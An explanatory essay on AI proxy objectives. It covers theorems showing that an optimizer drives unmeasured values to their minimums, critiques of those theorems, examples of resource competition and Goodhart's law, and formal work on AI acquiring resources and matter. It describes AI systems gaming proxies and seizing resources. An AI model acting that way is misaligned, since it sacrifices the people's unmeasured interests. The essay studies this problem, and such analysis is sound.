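# Whether what an AI's objective leaves out competes for resources with what it measures

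## A model of an AI that is told only part of what people want

Designers usually tell an AI system what to do by giving it an objective, which is a score that the system tries to maximize. They compute the score from things they can measure, so it rarely covers everything they care about. A video company can count clicks and minutes watched, but it has no comparable way to count whether viewers come away better informed or on better terms with their neighbours. Researchers call such a partial score a proxy. AI safety researchers have long worried that a powerful enough system will raise its proxy at the expense of whatever the proxy leaves out.

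Besides its assumptions about AI, the worry assumes that damaging what the objective omits frees resources that can raise the proxy, such as money, land or people's attention. Where the damage frees no such resources, a system that only maximizes its score gains nothing from it. Some formal arguments assume that it always frees some.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, makes one such argument, which later authors have built on. It opens with King Midas, the Greek king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved because his food turned to gold too. Midas got exactly what he asked for, but he had asked for only part of what he wanted. In the story, gold and bread draw on the same matter, so more gold means less bread.

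### The parts of the model

The model describes a state of the world as a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L). Each number is the level of one attribute, a feature of the world that people value. The true utility U(s) gives the value of the whole state. U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising one attribute while the others stay the same always makes the state better. Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, the lowest level it can reach.

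Limits on resources and technology make some combinations of attribute levels impossible. A constraint function C turns the attribute levels into a single number, and a state s is feasible when C(s) ≤ 0. C can be read as the resources a state requires minus the resources available. The feasible set contains every state that someone could bring about, and on its frontier no attribute can go up unless another comes down. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that C, like U, is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Raising anything people value, by any amount and from any level, therefore requires more resources. They justify this assumption only briefly, by saying that C represents a physical constraint and forces trade-offs.

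In the model, the human can change the world only through a robot. ("Human" and "robot" stand for any designer and any AI system.) The human gives the robot a proxy, written Ũ, that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. These J are the measured attributes, and the rest are the omitted ones. The proxy may still weight the measured attributes exactly as the human would. The robot starts from an initial state and moves through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. The model does not specify the route, and the robot does not aim to reduce the omitted attributes.

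### Why the omitted attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in each measured attribute. If the robot's path converges to a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there.

The proof supposes the opposite and finds a contradiction. Let k be an omitted attribute that is still above its floor, so that zₖ > bₖ. Lower it by a small amount ε, small enough to stay above the floor. The proxy does not depend on k, so the score stays the same. The bill, however, goes down, because C is strictly increasing:

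C(z − εeₖ) < C(z) ≤ 0,

where eₖ is the list with a 1 in place k and zeros elsewhere. There is now some slack. Because C is continuous, the robot can spend a little of that slack on a measured attribute j, raising it by some δ > 0 while keeping C(z − εeₖ + δeⱼ) ≤ 0. The new state is feasible and its proxy score is higher than that of z. So z was not the best state for the proxy, and the path cannot have settled there.

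The key step in this proof is that lowering an omitted attribute releases capacity, which follows from the assumption that C is strictly increasing. The proof doesn't use true utility or any fact about how the robot works. A summary of the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of safety research, states the premise separately: improving an attribute usually takes resources, and getting more resources often means sacrificing some attribute. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had earlier made the point informally, in a line that a referee quotes in NeurIPS's reports on *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020): a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Both informal versions describe what usually or often happens, while the theorem assumes that C increases with every attribute everywhere.

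Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that the end state may not be bad. The omitted attributes may matter little, or their floors may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. Take any level of utility u, however low, and collect all the states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least u, ignoring the floors. The condition is that this collection is compact for every u. Compact here means closed and bounded, so changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. The condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute, a low enough floor for that attribute guarantees that maximizing the proxy brings true utility down to u or below. The argument reuses the exchange from Theorem 1. Among the states worth at least u, one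 has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, the robot can beat that score by cutting the omitted attribute further, which takes it to a state outside the collection, worth less than u.

When the condition holds, the reason is usually diminishing returns. As a measured attribute grows, each further unit of capacity devoted to it adds less utility, until it is no longer worth giving up unmeasured attributes to get more. If returns never diminish, the condition can fail. For example, if utility is x + y and the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the robot can trade y for x one for one forever, and utility stays at 5 however low y goes.

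### The recommender example

The paper illustrates the model with a system that ranks posts or videos for users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited space on a screen. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, because well-being in particular is extremely hard to measure. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from real feeds.

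With the floors at zero, the best feasible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. A robot that maximizes revenue plus engagement quality brings each of those to √50, about 7.07, and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of 14.1. Whether this makes people worse off depends on where they started. A site at (1, 1, 7, 7), with low revenue and engagement quality but high diversity and well-being, has a total of 16 and ends up 1.9 worse off. A site at (3, 3, 3, 3), well inside the feasible set, has a total of 12 and ends up 2.1 better off, even though the robot has reduced two of the four attributes its designer values to zero.

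The route from (1, 1, 7, 7) is worth following. Suppose the robot stays on the frontier, raising the two measured attributes together and lowering the two omitted ones together:

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

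Utility climbs at first, because revenue and engagement start out scarce and a little capacity raises them a lot. It peaks at the true optimum, then falls back to its starting value of 16 when the proxy reaches 14. All of the loss relative to the start comes in the last 0.14 of the proxy score. When the capacity used is a sum of squares, an attribute near zero takes up almost none, so removing the last of it frees almost nothing, but a maximizer removes it anyway. The proof of Theorem 1 requires only that the released capacity be more than zero, so very slight competition between attributes is enough to produce the full result if the robot optimizes to the very end.

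A sum of squares also causes a problem for the example because it rises with an attribute only while that attribute is positive. Below zero, lowering an attribute further makes its square larger and uses up capacity. C is then no longer strictly increasing, so the theorems no longer apply. With floors of −10, for instance, the robot still stops at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where diversity and well-being are well above their floors. According to the caption of the paper's plot, the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2. The compactness condition does hold, but the assumption about C fails as soon as the floors drop below zero. Unlimited loss is also impossible here, because no feasible state has a total below −20. The example can show a limited loss from some starting points and a gain from others.

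The table also illustrates one remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility it adds per unit of capacity it takes up, which in this example is 1/(2sᵢ). At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two about 0.07. If the proxy counts the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the robot does not waste what it takes from the others, then near the current state any rise in the proxy also raises true utility. The human monitors the robot and changes the proxy, or switches the robot off, before this stops being true, which in this example happens at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all the sensitivities are equal. One of the NeurIPS referees objected that nobody can work out the sensitivities without knowing both U and C, and that a human who knew U could give it to the robot directly. The paper's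 other remedy is to forbid the robot to change the omitted attributes. The same referee pointed out that in a changing world this can require the robot to interfere. If the height of a growing tree is an omitted attribute, for example, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back.

### Neth's objections and his two replacement conditions

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition to add to it. His example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, each with a floor of zero. True utility is x + y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Because 2ˣ increases with x even when x is negative, and likewise for y, this constraint meets the assumption about C at any floor. True utility is highest when x and y are both about 3.32. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0.

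Compactness holds in this example, but it doesn't determine whether the robot does harm. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the robot starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). Beauty's floor limits the damage, and the theorem covers only what would happen if that floor were low enough. With the floor at −10, the robot ends with a total utility of about −5.7, and with the floor at −100, about −95.7. Happiness never exceeds 4.33, so even an unlimited loss of beauty adds less than a tenth of a unit of happiness. The size of the disaster in Theorem 2 therefore depends almost entirely on how far the omitted attribute can fall, and hardly at all on what the robot gains in return.

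Neth also objects that compactness is too strict because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If utility can't fall below some value, every state that satisfies the constraint is worth at least that value, and because the condition ignores floors, those states extend downwards without end. Neth passes x + y through a sigmoid, a curve that squeezes all numbers into the range between 0 and 1 and keeps them in order. Every state keeps its rank, the robot ends in the same corner, and people who start from (3, 3) still end up worse off, but compactness fails. This is probably the more damaging objection, because a condition that can fail while every judgment of better and worse stays the same is a poor explanation of why things got worse.

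Neth replaces it with two conditions that depend only on how states compare. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds when every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Theorem 1 shows that the robot drives all the omitted attributes to their floors, so under Minimal Balance it misses the best feasible state. The recommender example satisfies this condition, and the shortfall is 5.9 wherever the site began. But missing the best state is a weak criticism, because the robot can still do a good deal of good, as it does from (3, 3, 3, 3).

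Actual Balance, which compares outcomes with the status quo, requires that some omitted attribute start above its floor and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than the start. By Theorem 1, maximizing the proxy then leaves things worse than they started. In the example of happiness and beauty, the condition correctly holds at (3, 3), where maximizing the proxy causes a loss, and fails at (2, 2), where it doesn't. When the proxy omits several attributes, a loss can occur even if Actual Balance fails. At the site that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), the robot leaves things worse off, but the condition fails because a state with either well-being or diversity at zero and the other three attributes at 5.77 has a total of 17.3, above the starting total of 16. The condition does hold at (3, 3, 6, 6), where the total is 18.

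Neth defends Actual Balance with the example of a university department that maximizes its publication count. The papers it publishes today have some significance, and no number of additional papers would make up for reducing that significance to the minimum. This is plausible for research, but it is a judgment about one department and one attribute, and a different proxy in a different setting would need a separate judgment.

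Both conditions help to show that it is bad for omitted attributes to be at their minimum values, but neither gives a reason to think they will fall that far. To show that they will, Neth relies on Theorem 1 and keeps its assumption that the cost function (his name for C) is strictly increasing. Another NeurIPS referee had already singled out this assumption, writing that the requirements of strict increase "are doing a lot of work" and that the paper hardly discusses the intuition behind them. The referee's paraphrase of Theorem 1 shows why the assumption matters: if a step in one direction always leaves more to be gained in every other direction, the agent does best to keep taking that step until it can go no further.

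Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, drop the assumption and allow the feasible set to have any shape, provided it is bounded. They also use a different proxy, which counts every attribute and can be wrong only in how it trades one against another. In their example, a restaurant's AI system values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it gives meals too much weight and ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely. They prove that some proxy of this type drives true utility down to a given level η or lower exactly when the frontier contains a state whose true utility is η or lower. This is a weaker kind of result than Theorem 1, because it establishes when a harmful proxy exists but not how likely anyone is to end up with one. The harm also depends on the shape of the feasible set. If one feasible state has the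 most of every attribute, it is the only state on the frontier, and every proxy that increases with all the attributes leads to it.

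## What it means for two attributes to compete

Theorem 1 rests on the assumption that the constraint function C rises whenever any attribute rises. In terms of resources, that one assumption contains three claims:

- Raising an attribute uses up some capacity, whatever its current level.
- Lowering an attribute releases capacity.
- The robot can spend the released capacity on any measured attribute.

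In the model, accepting one of these claims means accepting the others, because C is a single number that depends only on the current state. If moving an attribute from 4 to 5 raises C, moving it back lowers C by the same amount, which frees resources the robot can use for anything. Each claim has exceptions outside the model.

### Free, sunk and earmarked

Suppose a town has to repaint a bridge, and its residents prefer green to grey. If the two paints cost the same and last equally well, green takes no more resources than grey, so the residents' preference doesn't compete with cost or durability. But an AI system whose objective covers only cost and durability gains nothing by choosing one colour over the other, so it may still choose grey.

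Other attributes take resources to raise but release none when they fall. Immunizing a district's children against measles takes doses of vaccine and hours of nurses' time. Removing the children's immunity afterwards, if that were possible, would recover neither. No function of the current state can represent this, because the resources used depend on the direction of the change. Cancelling next year's vaccinations would still save money. The claim that lowering an attribute releases capacity is therefore most plausible for attributes that need constant upkeep, such as clean streets, and least plausible for those whose resources have already been spent.

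Released capacity can also be useless for the proxy. Suppose a charity pays for a city's library on condition that the city returns whatever it doesn't spend. Closing the library on Sundays saves money, but that money goes back to the charity, so a system whose objective counts only bus punctuality can't use it to hire drivers.

The simplest formal version gives each attribute its own budget. Let x be the measured attribute and y the omitted one, each ranging from 0 to 10. A single constraint, C ≤ 0, expresses both upper limits if C is the larger of x − 10 and y − 10. This C is continuous and never falls when an attribute rises, but it isn't strictly increasing. For example, when x is 10, lowering y from 5 to 4 leaves C at zero.

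No continuous, strictly increasing C can describe this feasible set. Any continuous C that describes it must equal zero at (10, 5), because that state is feasible and the slightest increase in x makes it infeasible. The same is true at (10, 4). But a strictly increasing C would be lower at (10, 4) than at (10, 5). Requiring C to be strictly increasing is therefore an assumption about which states are possible, and no continuous C can satisfy it when the attributes have separate budgets.

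A robot that maximizes the proxy x in this world ends with x at 10 and y anywhere from 0 to 10. The final level of y depends on the robot's route and on accidents, so the damage is hard to state as a single number. Neth defines two measures. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state the robot reaches, and actual proxy loss uses the starting state instead of the best one. Both definitions assume that only one state maximizes the proxy. When several do, he suggests looking at the worst of them or assigning probabilities to the robot's possible paths. If true utility is x + y, the ideal loss with separate budgets can be anything from 0 to 10. From a start at (6, 6), people could end up anywhere from 8 units of utility better off to 2 units worse off.

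The worst of those outcomes, (10, 0), is also where a robot would end up if the two attributes drew on one budget, but people can avoid it more easily when the budgets are separate. A tiny penalty for changing y would then keep y at 6 without lowering the robot's score. With a shared budget, the penalty would have to outweigh what the robot gains by cutting y.

Many budgets overlap only in part, so two attributes can compete at some levels and not at others. Suppose that x needs machine time, which runs out at x = 10, and that both attributes need labour, which limits x + y to 15. While y is below 5, machine time is the bottleneck, and cutting y doesn't raise x. Above 5, labour is the bottleneck, and each extra unit of y lowers the maximum x by one. A robot that starts at x = 7 and y = 8 has to cut y to 5 to get x up to 10, and then has no reason to cut y further.

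### The best score at each level of the omitted attribute

One function covers all of these cases. Hold the omitted attribute at some level y, let the robot do as well as it can on the proxy, and write h(y) for the score it reaches:

h(y) = the maximum of Ũ over all feasible states in which the omitted attribute equals y.

The robot's highest possible score is the highest value of h, so a robot that maximizes the proxy ends at a level of y where h peaks. Two attributes compete over any range in which h falls as y rises, because a higher level of the omitted attribute there means a lower best score for the robot.

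The shape of h then determines what happens to y. In each row of this table, the proxy is x, x can't go below 0, and y can range from 0 to 10.

| Limit on x | h(y) | Shape of h | Where the robot leaves y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 10 − y | 10 − y | falls | at its floor, 0 |
| x ≤ 10 | 10 | flat | anywhere from 0 to 10 |
| x ≤ 10 − (y − 4)²/4 | 10 − (y − 4)²/4 | rises, then falls | at 4 |
| x ≤ y | y | rises | at its maximum, 10 |

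The final score is 10 in every row, so a designer who sees only the score can't tell whether the robot has wiped out y, ignored it or raised it as high as it will go.

When h is hump-shaped, the robot keeps y at the level that maximizes the proxy, which may differ from the level that is best for people. If true utility is x + y, the robot's choice of (10, 4) gives a utility of 14, while (9, 6) would give 15. Omitting y from the proxy therefore lowers utility, but by far less than if y fell to its floor. When h rises throughout, the omission does no harm, because getting more x requires more y as well.

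A drawing can show the same facts. One NeurIPS referee thought *Consequences of Misaligned AI* would be easier to follow with a picture for each theorem and a convex feasible region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its states. In the drawing, the horizontal axis is the measured attribute, the vertical axis is the omitted one, and the feasible states are shaded. h(y) is how far the shading extends to the right at height y. The robot goes to the rightmost point of the shaded region, and the height of that point is the final level of the omitted attribute.

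In the first row of the table, the region is a triangle whose right side slopes left as it rises, so its rightmost point is at the bottom. With separate budgets, the region is a square, so all points on its right edge are equally far right. With the hump, the region bulges to the right at a height of 4. In the last row, the region is widest at the top, and its rightmost point is the upper corner. All four regions are convex, so convexity doesn't determine whether attributes compete.

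If C is strictly increasing, h must fall everywhere, by the same exchange that proves Theorem 1. The converse is nearly true when there is one measured attribute and one omitted one. If h is continuous and falls everywhere, and the robot can always choose less x than the maximum, then x − h(y) is a strictly increasing constraint function for the same feasible set.

The conclusion of Theorem 1 needs much less than this. It only requires h to be higher at y's floor than anywhere else, so h can rise and fall elsewhere. But this weaker condition is enough only if the robot finds the highest peak, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume. A robot that makes small improvements and never accepts a lower score could stop at a smaller peak, where y is well above its floor.

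When the proxy omits several attributes, h depends on all of their levels together. Scarcity may force trade-offs among these attributes, but a trade-off endangers an omitted attribute only when it is with something the proxy counts. Suppose the limits are x ≤ 10 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 10, where the proxy counts x and omits y₁ and y₂. The two omitted attributes trade off against each other, but h is flat in both, so the robot gains nothing by lowering either.

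### Weak competition and exact maximizers

Suppose the limit is x + 0.001y ≤ 10, with y again between 0 and 10. Cutting y from 10 to 0 raises the highest x the robot can reach from 9.99 to 10, and an exact maximizer will make that cut to gain 0.01 of x. If the limit were x + y ≤ 10, the same cut would gain 10 units of x. The robot ends at (10, 0) under either limit, because the theorem depends on whether h falls, not on how steeply.

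The steepness matters as soon as the robot stops short of the maximum. Let k be the amount of x the robot must give up for each unit of y, so that the limit is x + ky ≤ 10. A robot designed to accept 99.9% of the maximum accepts any feasible state where x is at least 9.99, so y can be as high as 0.01/k. When k is 1, y can be no higher than 0.01, so accepting slightly less than the maximum protects almost nothing. When k is 0.001, y can stay at 10.

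However, leaving room for y doesn't guarantee that y will be preserved. The state (9.99, 0) also meets the 99.9% standard. Within the range of scores it accepts, the system has no reason to cut or keep y, just like the robot with separate budgets. People would need to add some protection for y, such as a penalty for changing it, but under weak competition even a very small penalty would be enough.

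People also lose less by stopping early when competition is weak. Neth proposes "chill optimization," in which people let a system maximize a proxy until they notice that things are getting worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. They have to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but they don't have to measure it. Suppose true utility is x + y, k is 0.001 and the robot starts at (9, 10). If it cuts y only when it has to, it can first raise x to 9.99, which raises true utility from 19 to 19.99. Each further 0.001 of x lowers y by a whole unit. People who stop the robot when x reaches 9.99 give up only the last 0.01 of x. If k were 1, keeping y at even half its maximum would mean giving up 5 units of x.

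We can't safely assume that every system maximizes its objective exactly, or that every system stops early after modest optimization, so any forecast has to account for how strongly the attributes compete. Theorem 1 gives the direction in which an exact maximizer pushes an omitted attribute, but not how soon this happens. As Neth points out, we can't infer the speed of convergence without further assumptions about the robot's path.

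### Efficiency gains and mutually beneficial deals

One objection to the model is that it rules out efficiency gains and deals that benefit both sides. A household that heats its rooms with the windows open can close them and have a warmer home and more money. Two countries that settle a dispute by treaty can both avoid the losses of a war. Improvements like these seem impossible if more of anything good always uses up more resources. One reply is that every improvement does use some resources, since even working out what to do takes a little energy.

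The complaint is mistaken about which changes are feasible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow the initial state to be anywhere in the feasible set, including well inside the frontier. If the constraint is x + y ≤ 10, someone who starts at (2, 2) can raise both attributes by moving to (4, 4). The household with its windows open is also inside the frontier.

The complaint has force if C is read literally as the amount of resources a state uses. On that reading, (4, 4) has to consume more than (2, 2), whereas the household burns less gas after closing its windows. But the theorems depend only on which states have C at or below zero, so C can instead be an index of how close a state is to the frontier. The slack in a state then includes both wasted and unspent resources. One of the NeurIPS referees asked for a clearer account of what "resources" means in the paper, and the answer matters here.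 If C measures actual consumption, any waste that people could eliminate is a counterexample to the assumption. If C is an index of feasibility, waste is no problem, but the remark that C represents a physical constraint does less to justify the assumption, because energy or money can be limited without every attribute drawing on it.

Deals work in a similar way. An attribute can be one person's well-being, so a deal that benefits two people raises two attributes. By definition, such moves are possible from inside the frontier but not from a point on it. Total utility can still rise on the frontier, as it did at first in the recommender example. The model therefore doesn't treat value as a fixed sum. Neth comes closer to doing so when he defends Minimal Balance by picturing the attributes as parties bargaining over how to divide fixed resources, where no party can add to the total.

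The reply that improvements always take resources is probably true, but it doesn't show that lowering an omitted attribute releases capacity the robot can use, which Theorem 1 requires. Insulating a loft costs money, but afterwards the house is warmer and cheaper to run. Tearing the insulation out would not get the owner's money back, and it would raise the heating bills.

The reply also works against the theorem, because cutting an omitted attribute is itself a change and must take effort. In the example where k is 0.001, suppose that removing all ten units of y takes effort that could have produced 0.02 of x. The robot would give up 0.02 of x to gain 0.01, so it does better to leave y alone. If the gain recurs every year but the effort doesn't, a robot that counts its total x over many years breaks even after two years and gains after that. So the effort of making changes protects omitted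 attributes from weak competition over short periods, but it may not over long ones.

The model does exclude an edge of the feasible set along which the two attributes rise together. In the last row of the table, where x can't exceed y, a robot at (3, 3) can get more x only by raising y, just as a farm's harvest might not be able to grow until its soil improves. The state (3, 3) is on the edge of the feasible set, because no more x is possible at that level of y, but it isn't on the frontier, because both attributes can still go up. When C is strictly increasing, every state where C reaches zero is on the frontier, because an increase in one attribute requires a decrease in another.

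This affects what the robot does with any initial slack. For their more hopeful results, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an "efficient" robot, which doesn't destroy resources. It moves to a feasible state only if no other feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy while changing no attribute by more and at least one by less. Such a robot never raises an omitted attribute, because leaving that attribute at its original level would also be feasible, would give the same proxy score and would involve a smaller change.

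Under x + y ≤ 10, an efficient robot that starts at (2, 2) first uses all the slack to raise x, the measured attribute, which takes it to (8, 2). From there it can raise x only by cutting y, the omitted attribute. By definition, an efficient robot either lowers omitted attributes or leaves them unchanged, so the model leaves out any accidental benefit to people.

The argument that the robot never raises an omitted attribute also depends on C, because it assumes that the robot can always return the attribute to its earlier value. That is false if the measured attribute x can't exceed the omitted attribute y. To raise x from 3 to 5, the robot has to raise y from 3 to 5, and it can't return y to 3 while keeping x at 5. Under the same definition of efficiency, the robot then improves the omitted attribute at every step.

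### Competition and errors of measurement

A proxy can also fail when no attributes compete. People often discuss all proxy failures under the name Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart's remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse when used for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several ways in which optimizing for a metric can stop helping or start to do harm. In one, called regressional, the metric is a noisy measure of what people want, so selecting the highest scores also selects for lucky errors.

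*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which Drake Thomas published on the forum LessWrong in 2023, analyzes how bad the results of optimizing a proxy score can get. An option's proxy score is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is an error statistically independent of V. Optimizing means picking at random among the options that score above a threshold, and optimizing harder means raising the threshold.

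The result depends on how common extreme errors are. If the true value V and the error X both follow a normal distribution, very large values of either are so rare that a high score usually comes from a moderately high true value together with a moderately large error. If both have an average of zero and the same spread, the expected true value is half the score, however high the score is. A higher score therefore still means more of what people want on average, though the gain is only half the increase in the score.

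If the errors have a heavy tail, extreme errors are much more common, and the highest scores come almost entirely from error. When the tail of the error X is sufficiently heavier than the tail of the true value V, the expected true value first rises as the threshold goes up, then falls back towards the average for all options. The post calls this catastrophic because the optimization has achieved nothing. The outcome in Theorem 1 is much worse, because competition can push an omitted attribute to its minimum, whereas selecting for a high score can't make the expected true value worse than the average as long as the error is independent of the true value.

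The same kind of selection shows the difference in the two-attribute examples. Suppose someone picks feasible states uniformly at random and keeps only those where x is at least 9. With separate budgets, the average of y is 5 both before and after the selection. Under x + y ≤ 10, the average of y falls from about 3.3 to about 0.33, and it approaches zero as the threshold approaches 10. If true utility is x + y and the proxy is x, the proxy's error is −y. This error is independent of x when the budgets are separate, but not when the budget is shared, because a high x then leaves no room for a high y.

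The post lists independence among its strong assumptions and says it will probably fail in practice. For example, complicated plans are likely to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate. When independence fails, strong selection can produce results worse than a random choice, even if the evaluator is unbiased. A bad result from a highly optimized proxy is therefore not enough to show that optimizing the proxy took resources from something else.

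The two problems need different remedies. A more accurate measurement shrinks X and so reduces the damage from noise, but it doesn't help with competition, because in the resource model the proxy already measures x perfectly. To protect y in that model, designers have to include it in the objective, restrict changes to it or set aside resources for it that the robot can't use for x.

Two attributes can be correlated and still compete. Neth distinguishes proxies that count some of the things people value from proxies that count something else, which people use because they believe it is correlated with what they value. He notes that Theorem 1 also applies to the second kind, because it requires the proxy to increase with whatever it counts but doesn't require true utility to do so. Correlations describe the states that exist now, while h describes the best a robot could do at each level of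 the omitted attribute. Across a country, for example, schools with high test scores may also have good music teaching, because wealthy districts can pay for both. But each school's timetable has a fixed number of hours, so a principal who wants higher scores may still get them by cutting music.

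## Rival and nonrival goods, and whether everything is rival in the end

A school can spend an hour of its timetable on music or on test practice, but not on both. Any number of people can sing a song that pupils learn in that hour without leaving less of it for others. Economists call the hour rival and the song nonrival. Many of the things people value are nonrival. But a song still needs brains, paper or computer memory to hold it, and a powerful enough AI system could put that matter to another use. This is the main reply to the view that an AI system would have little reason to take nonrival goods.

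### Rivalry, exclusion and crowding

The definition of a nonrival good comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described goods that people enjoy in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes him as saying that one person's consumption of such a good "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". Rice is rival because Sally can't eat a grain that Bob has eaten, while a Bruckner symphony is nonrival because her enjoyment of it doesn't reduce his.

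Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) applied the distinction to production. His main example of a nonrival good is a design. Suppose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a disk drive, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output without repeating the design work. The ability to add, by contrast, is rival because it belongs to a particular person, who can't be in two places at once. Teaching a second person to add takes as much work as teaching the first. Software can turn an ability into a design, since anyone can copy a program that adds, although each running copy needs a chip.

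Rivalry is separate from excludability, which is whether an owner can keep others from using a thing. Romer treats rivalry as a purely technological property, and excludability as depending on both technology and the law. Copy protection makes a program excludable but leaves it nonrival. Fish in the open sea are rival, though nobody can keep others from catching them.

Excludability can make attributes compete even when no resource is scarce. Suppose an AI system maximizes a publisher's subscription income, and its objective omits public access to the articles. One more reader uses up nothing, but the publisher would lose subscribers if access were free. The best attainable income, h(y), therefore falls as public access y rises, and the system puts the articles behind a paywall.

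Many goods are nonrival only up to a point. More delivery vans don't slow other drivers on a quiet road, but they do at rush hour, so the number of deliveries competes with drivers' speed only when the road is busy. Other goods become more valuable as more people use them, and the political scientist Steven Weber called these anti-rival. His example is open-source software, and languages are another. A system that earns its score by answering questions in Welsh does better when more people speak Welsh, so over some range h rises with the number of speakers.

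### What a nonrival good still costs

A nonrival good can still compete with a measured attribute for resources. Rivalry concerns only the use of a thing that already exists, while the function h also depends on the resources needed to create and maintain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 to set up and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. Once the station is on the air, Bob can listen without taking anything away from Sally, but the 150 is money they could have spent on something else.

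A robot that maximizes a proxy may preserve something the proxy omits even if it would never have created it. Suppose the robot has 10 units of capacity and its proxy counts only steel, which takes one unit per tonne. The proxy omits an archive of medical research, which takes 4 units to create and 0.01 units to store. If no archive exists, the robot can make 10 tonnes of steel without creating one or 6 tonnes if it does, so it never creates it. If the archive already exists, keeping it lowers the maximum only from 10 tonnes to 9.99. The robot would gain only the storage capacity by deleting the archive, so it leaves the archive alone if deletion would use more capacity than it frees.

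Romer calls nonrivalry an idealization. A design has to be stored on paper or a disk, but copying it costs so little compared with creating it that his theory can treat it as nonrival. We can't use that approximation to predict what an exact maximizer will do, because such a system acts on any gain above zero. But easy copying also protects nonrival goods. If the robot needs a particular disk, someone can first copy the archive to another one. The robot would have to take every disk that holds the archive to destroy it, whereas it could destroy one person's ability to add by taking only that person.

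Most of the inputs an AI system might want are rival. Land can sometimes serve two purposes, as when sheep graze under solar panels, but two buildings can't stand on the same spot. Nobody can burn the same fuel twice. A chip that is busy with one calculation isn't free for another, though anyone can reuse the result. People's attention is rival too, which matters for systems that recommend videos and posts. The attributes people value are more varied:

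| Omitted attribute | Can many people benefit at once? | Rival things it depends on | What a system could gain by lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | yes | storage, teachers' time | the storage and the time |
| Privacy | yes, since one person's privacy rarely reduces another's | very little | information it can use or sell |
| Biodiversity | yes, for example as a source of new medicines | land and water | room for farms or solar panels |
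| Trust | yes | the effort of keeping promises | one-off profits from cheating |

Whether a good is rival is an unreliable guide to whether it competes with a given proxy. When reducing biodiversity helps a proxy, it does so by freeing resources, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A company that invades its customers' privacy by reading their messages frees no land or energy, but it learns things that help it sell advertising. For trust, the answer depends on the period the proxy covers. A seller that cheats its customers makes more this month but may make less over ten years, so trust can compete with a monthly sales target while supporting a ten-year one.

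### The argument from matter and energy

Everything is arguably rival in the end, because even nonrival goods depend on physical things. Knowledge needs something to store it, and trust needs people to hold it, who in turn need food, air and warmth. All of these take up matter and energy, which are rival. A system that could turn any matter into something its proxy counts would therefore have a use for the matter that every good depends on, including the nonrival ones.

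*On Eating the Sun*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how far that use could extend. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the maximum speed of an ideal one-kilogram computer is proportional to its energy, most of which is in the form of mass. A similar limit applies to its memory. If more computing always raises the proxy, any kilogram of matter could in principle raise it.

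The claim that every good needs some matter or energy is hard to dispute. But the argument also requires that the system can gain more from converting that matter than it uses up in the process, and that the proxy keeps rising with more resources, however many the system already has. Lloyd's limit is the most computation that any technology could get from a kilogram of matter, so we can't infer from it whether a particular system could gain by dismantling a particular library.

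### A theorem about taking resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) give exact conditions under which an AI takes resources from a part of the world whose state doesn't matter to it. A convergent instrumental goal, such as acquiring money or energy, is one that helps achieve many different final goals.

Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions can change the region's state and use up or produce resources. Regions affect each other only through the agent's pool of resources. The agent's utility is a sum of separate values for the final states of the regions, and it chooses the feasible strategy with the highest total. The theorem uses four definitions:

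- The agent is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region has the same value for it.
- A *null action* produces no new resources.
- A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that may need resources to get started, preserves them at every step, and produces new resources at least once. If it needs nothing to get started, it is a *free lunch*.
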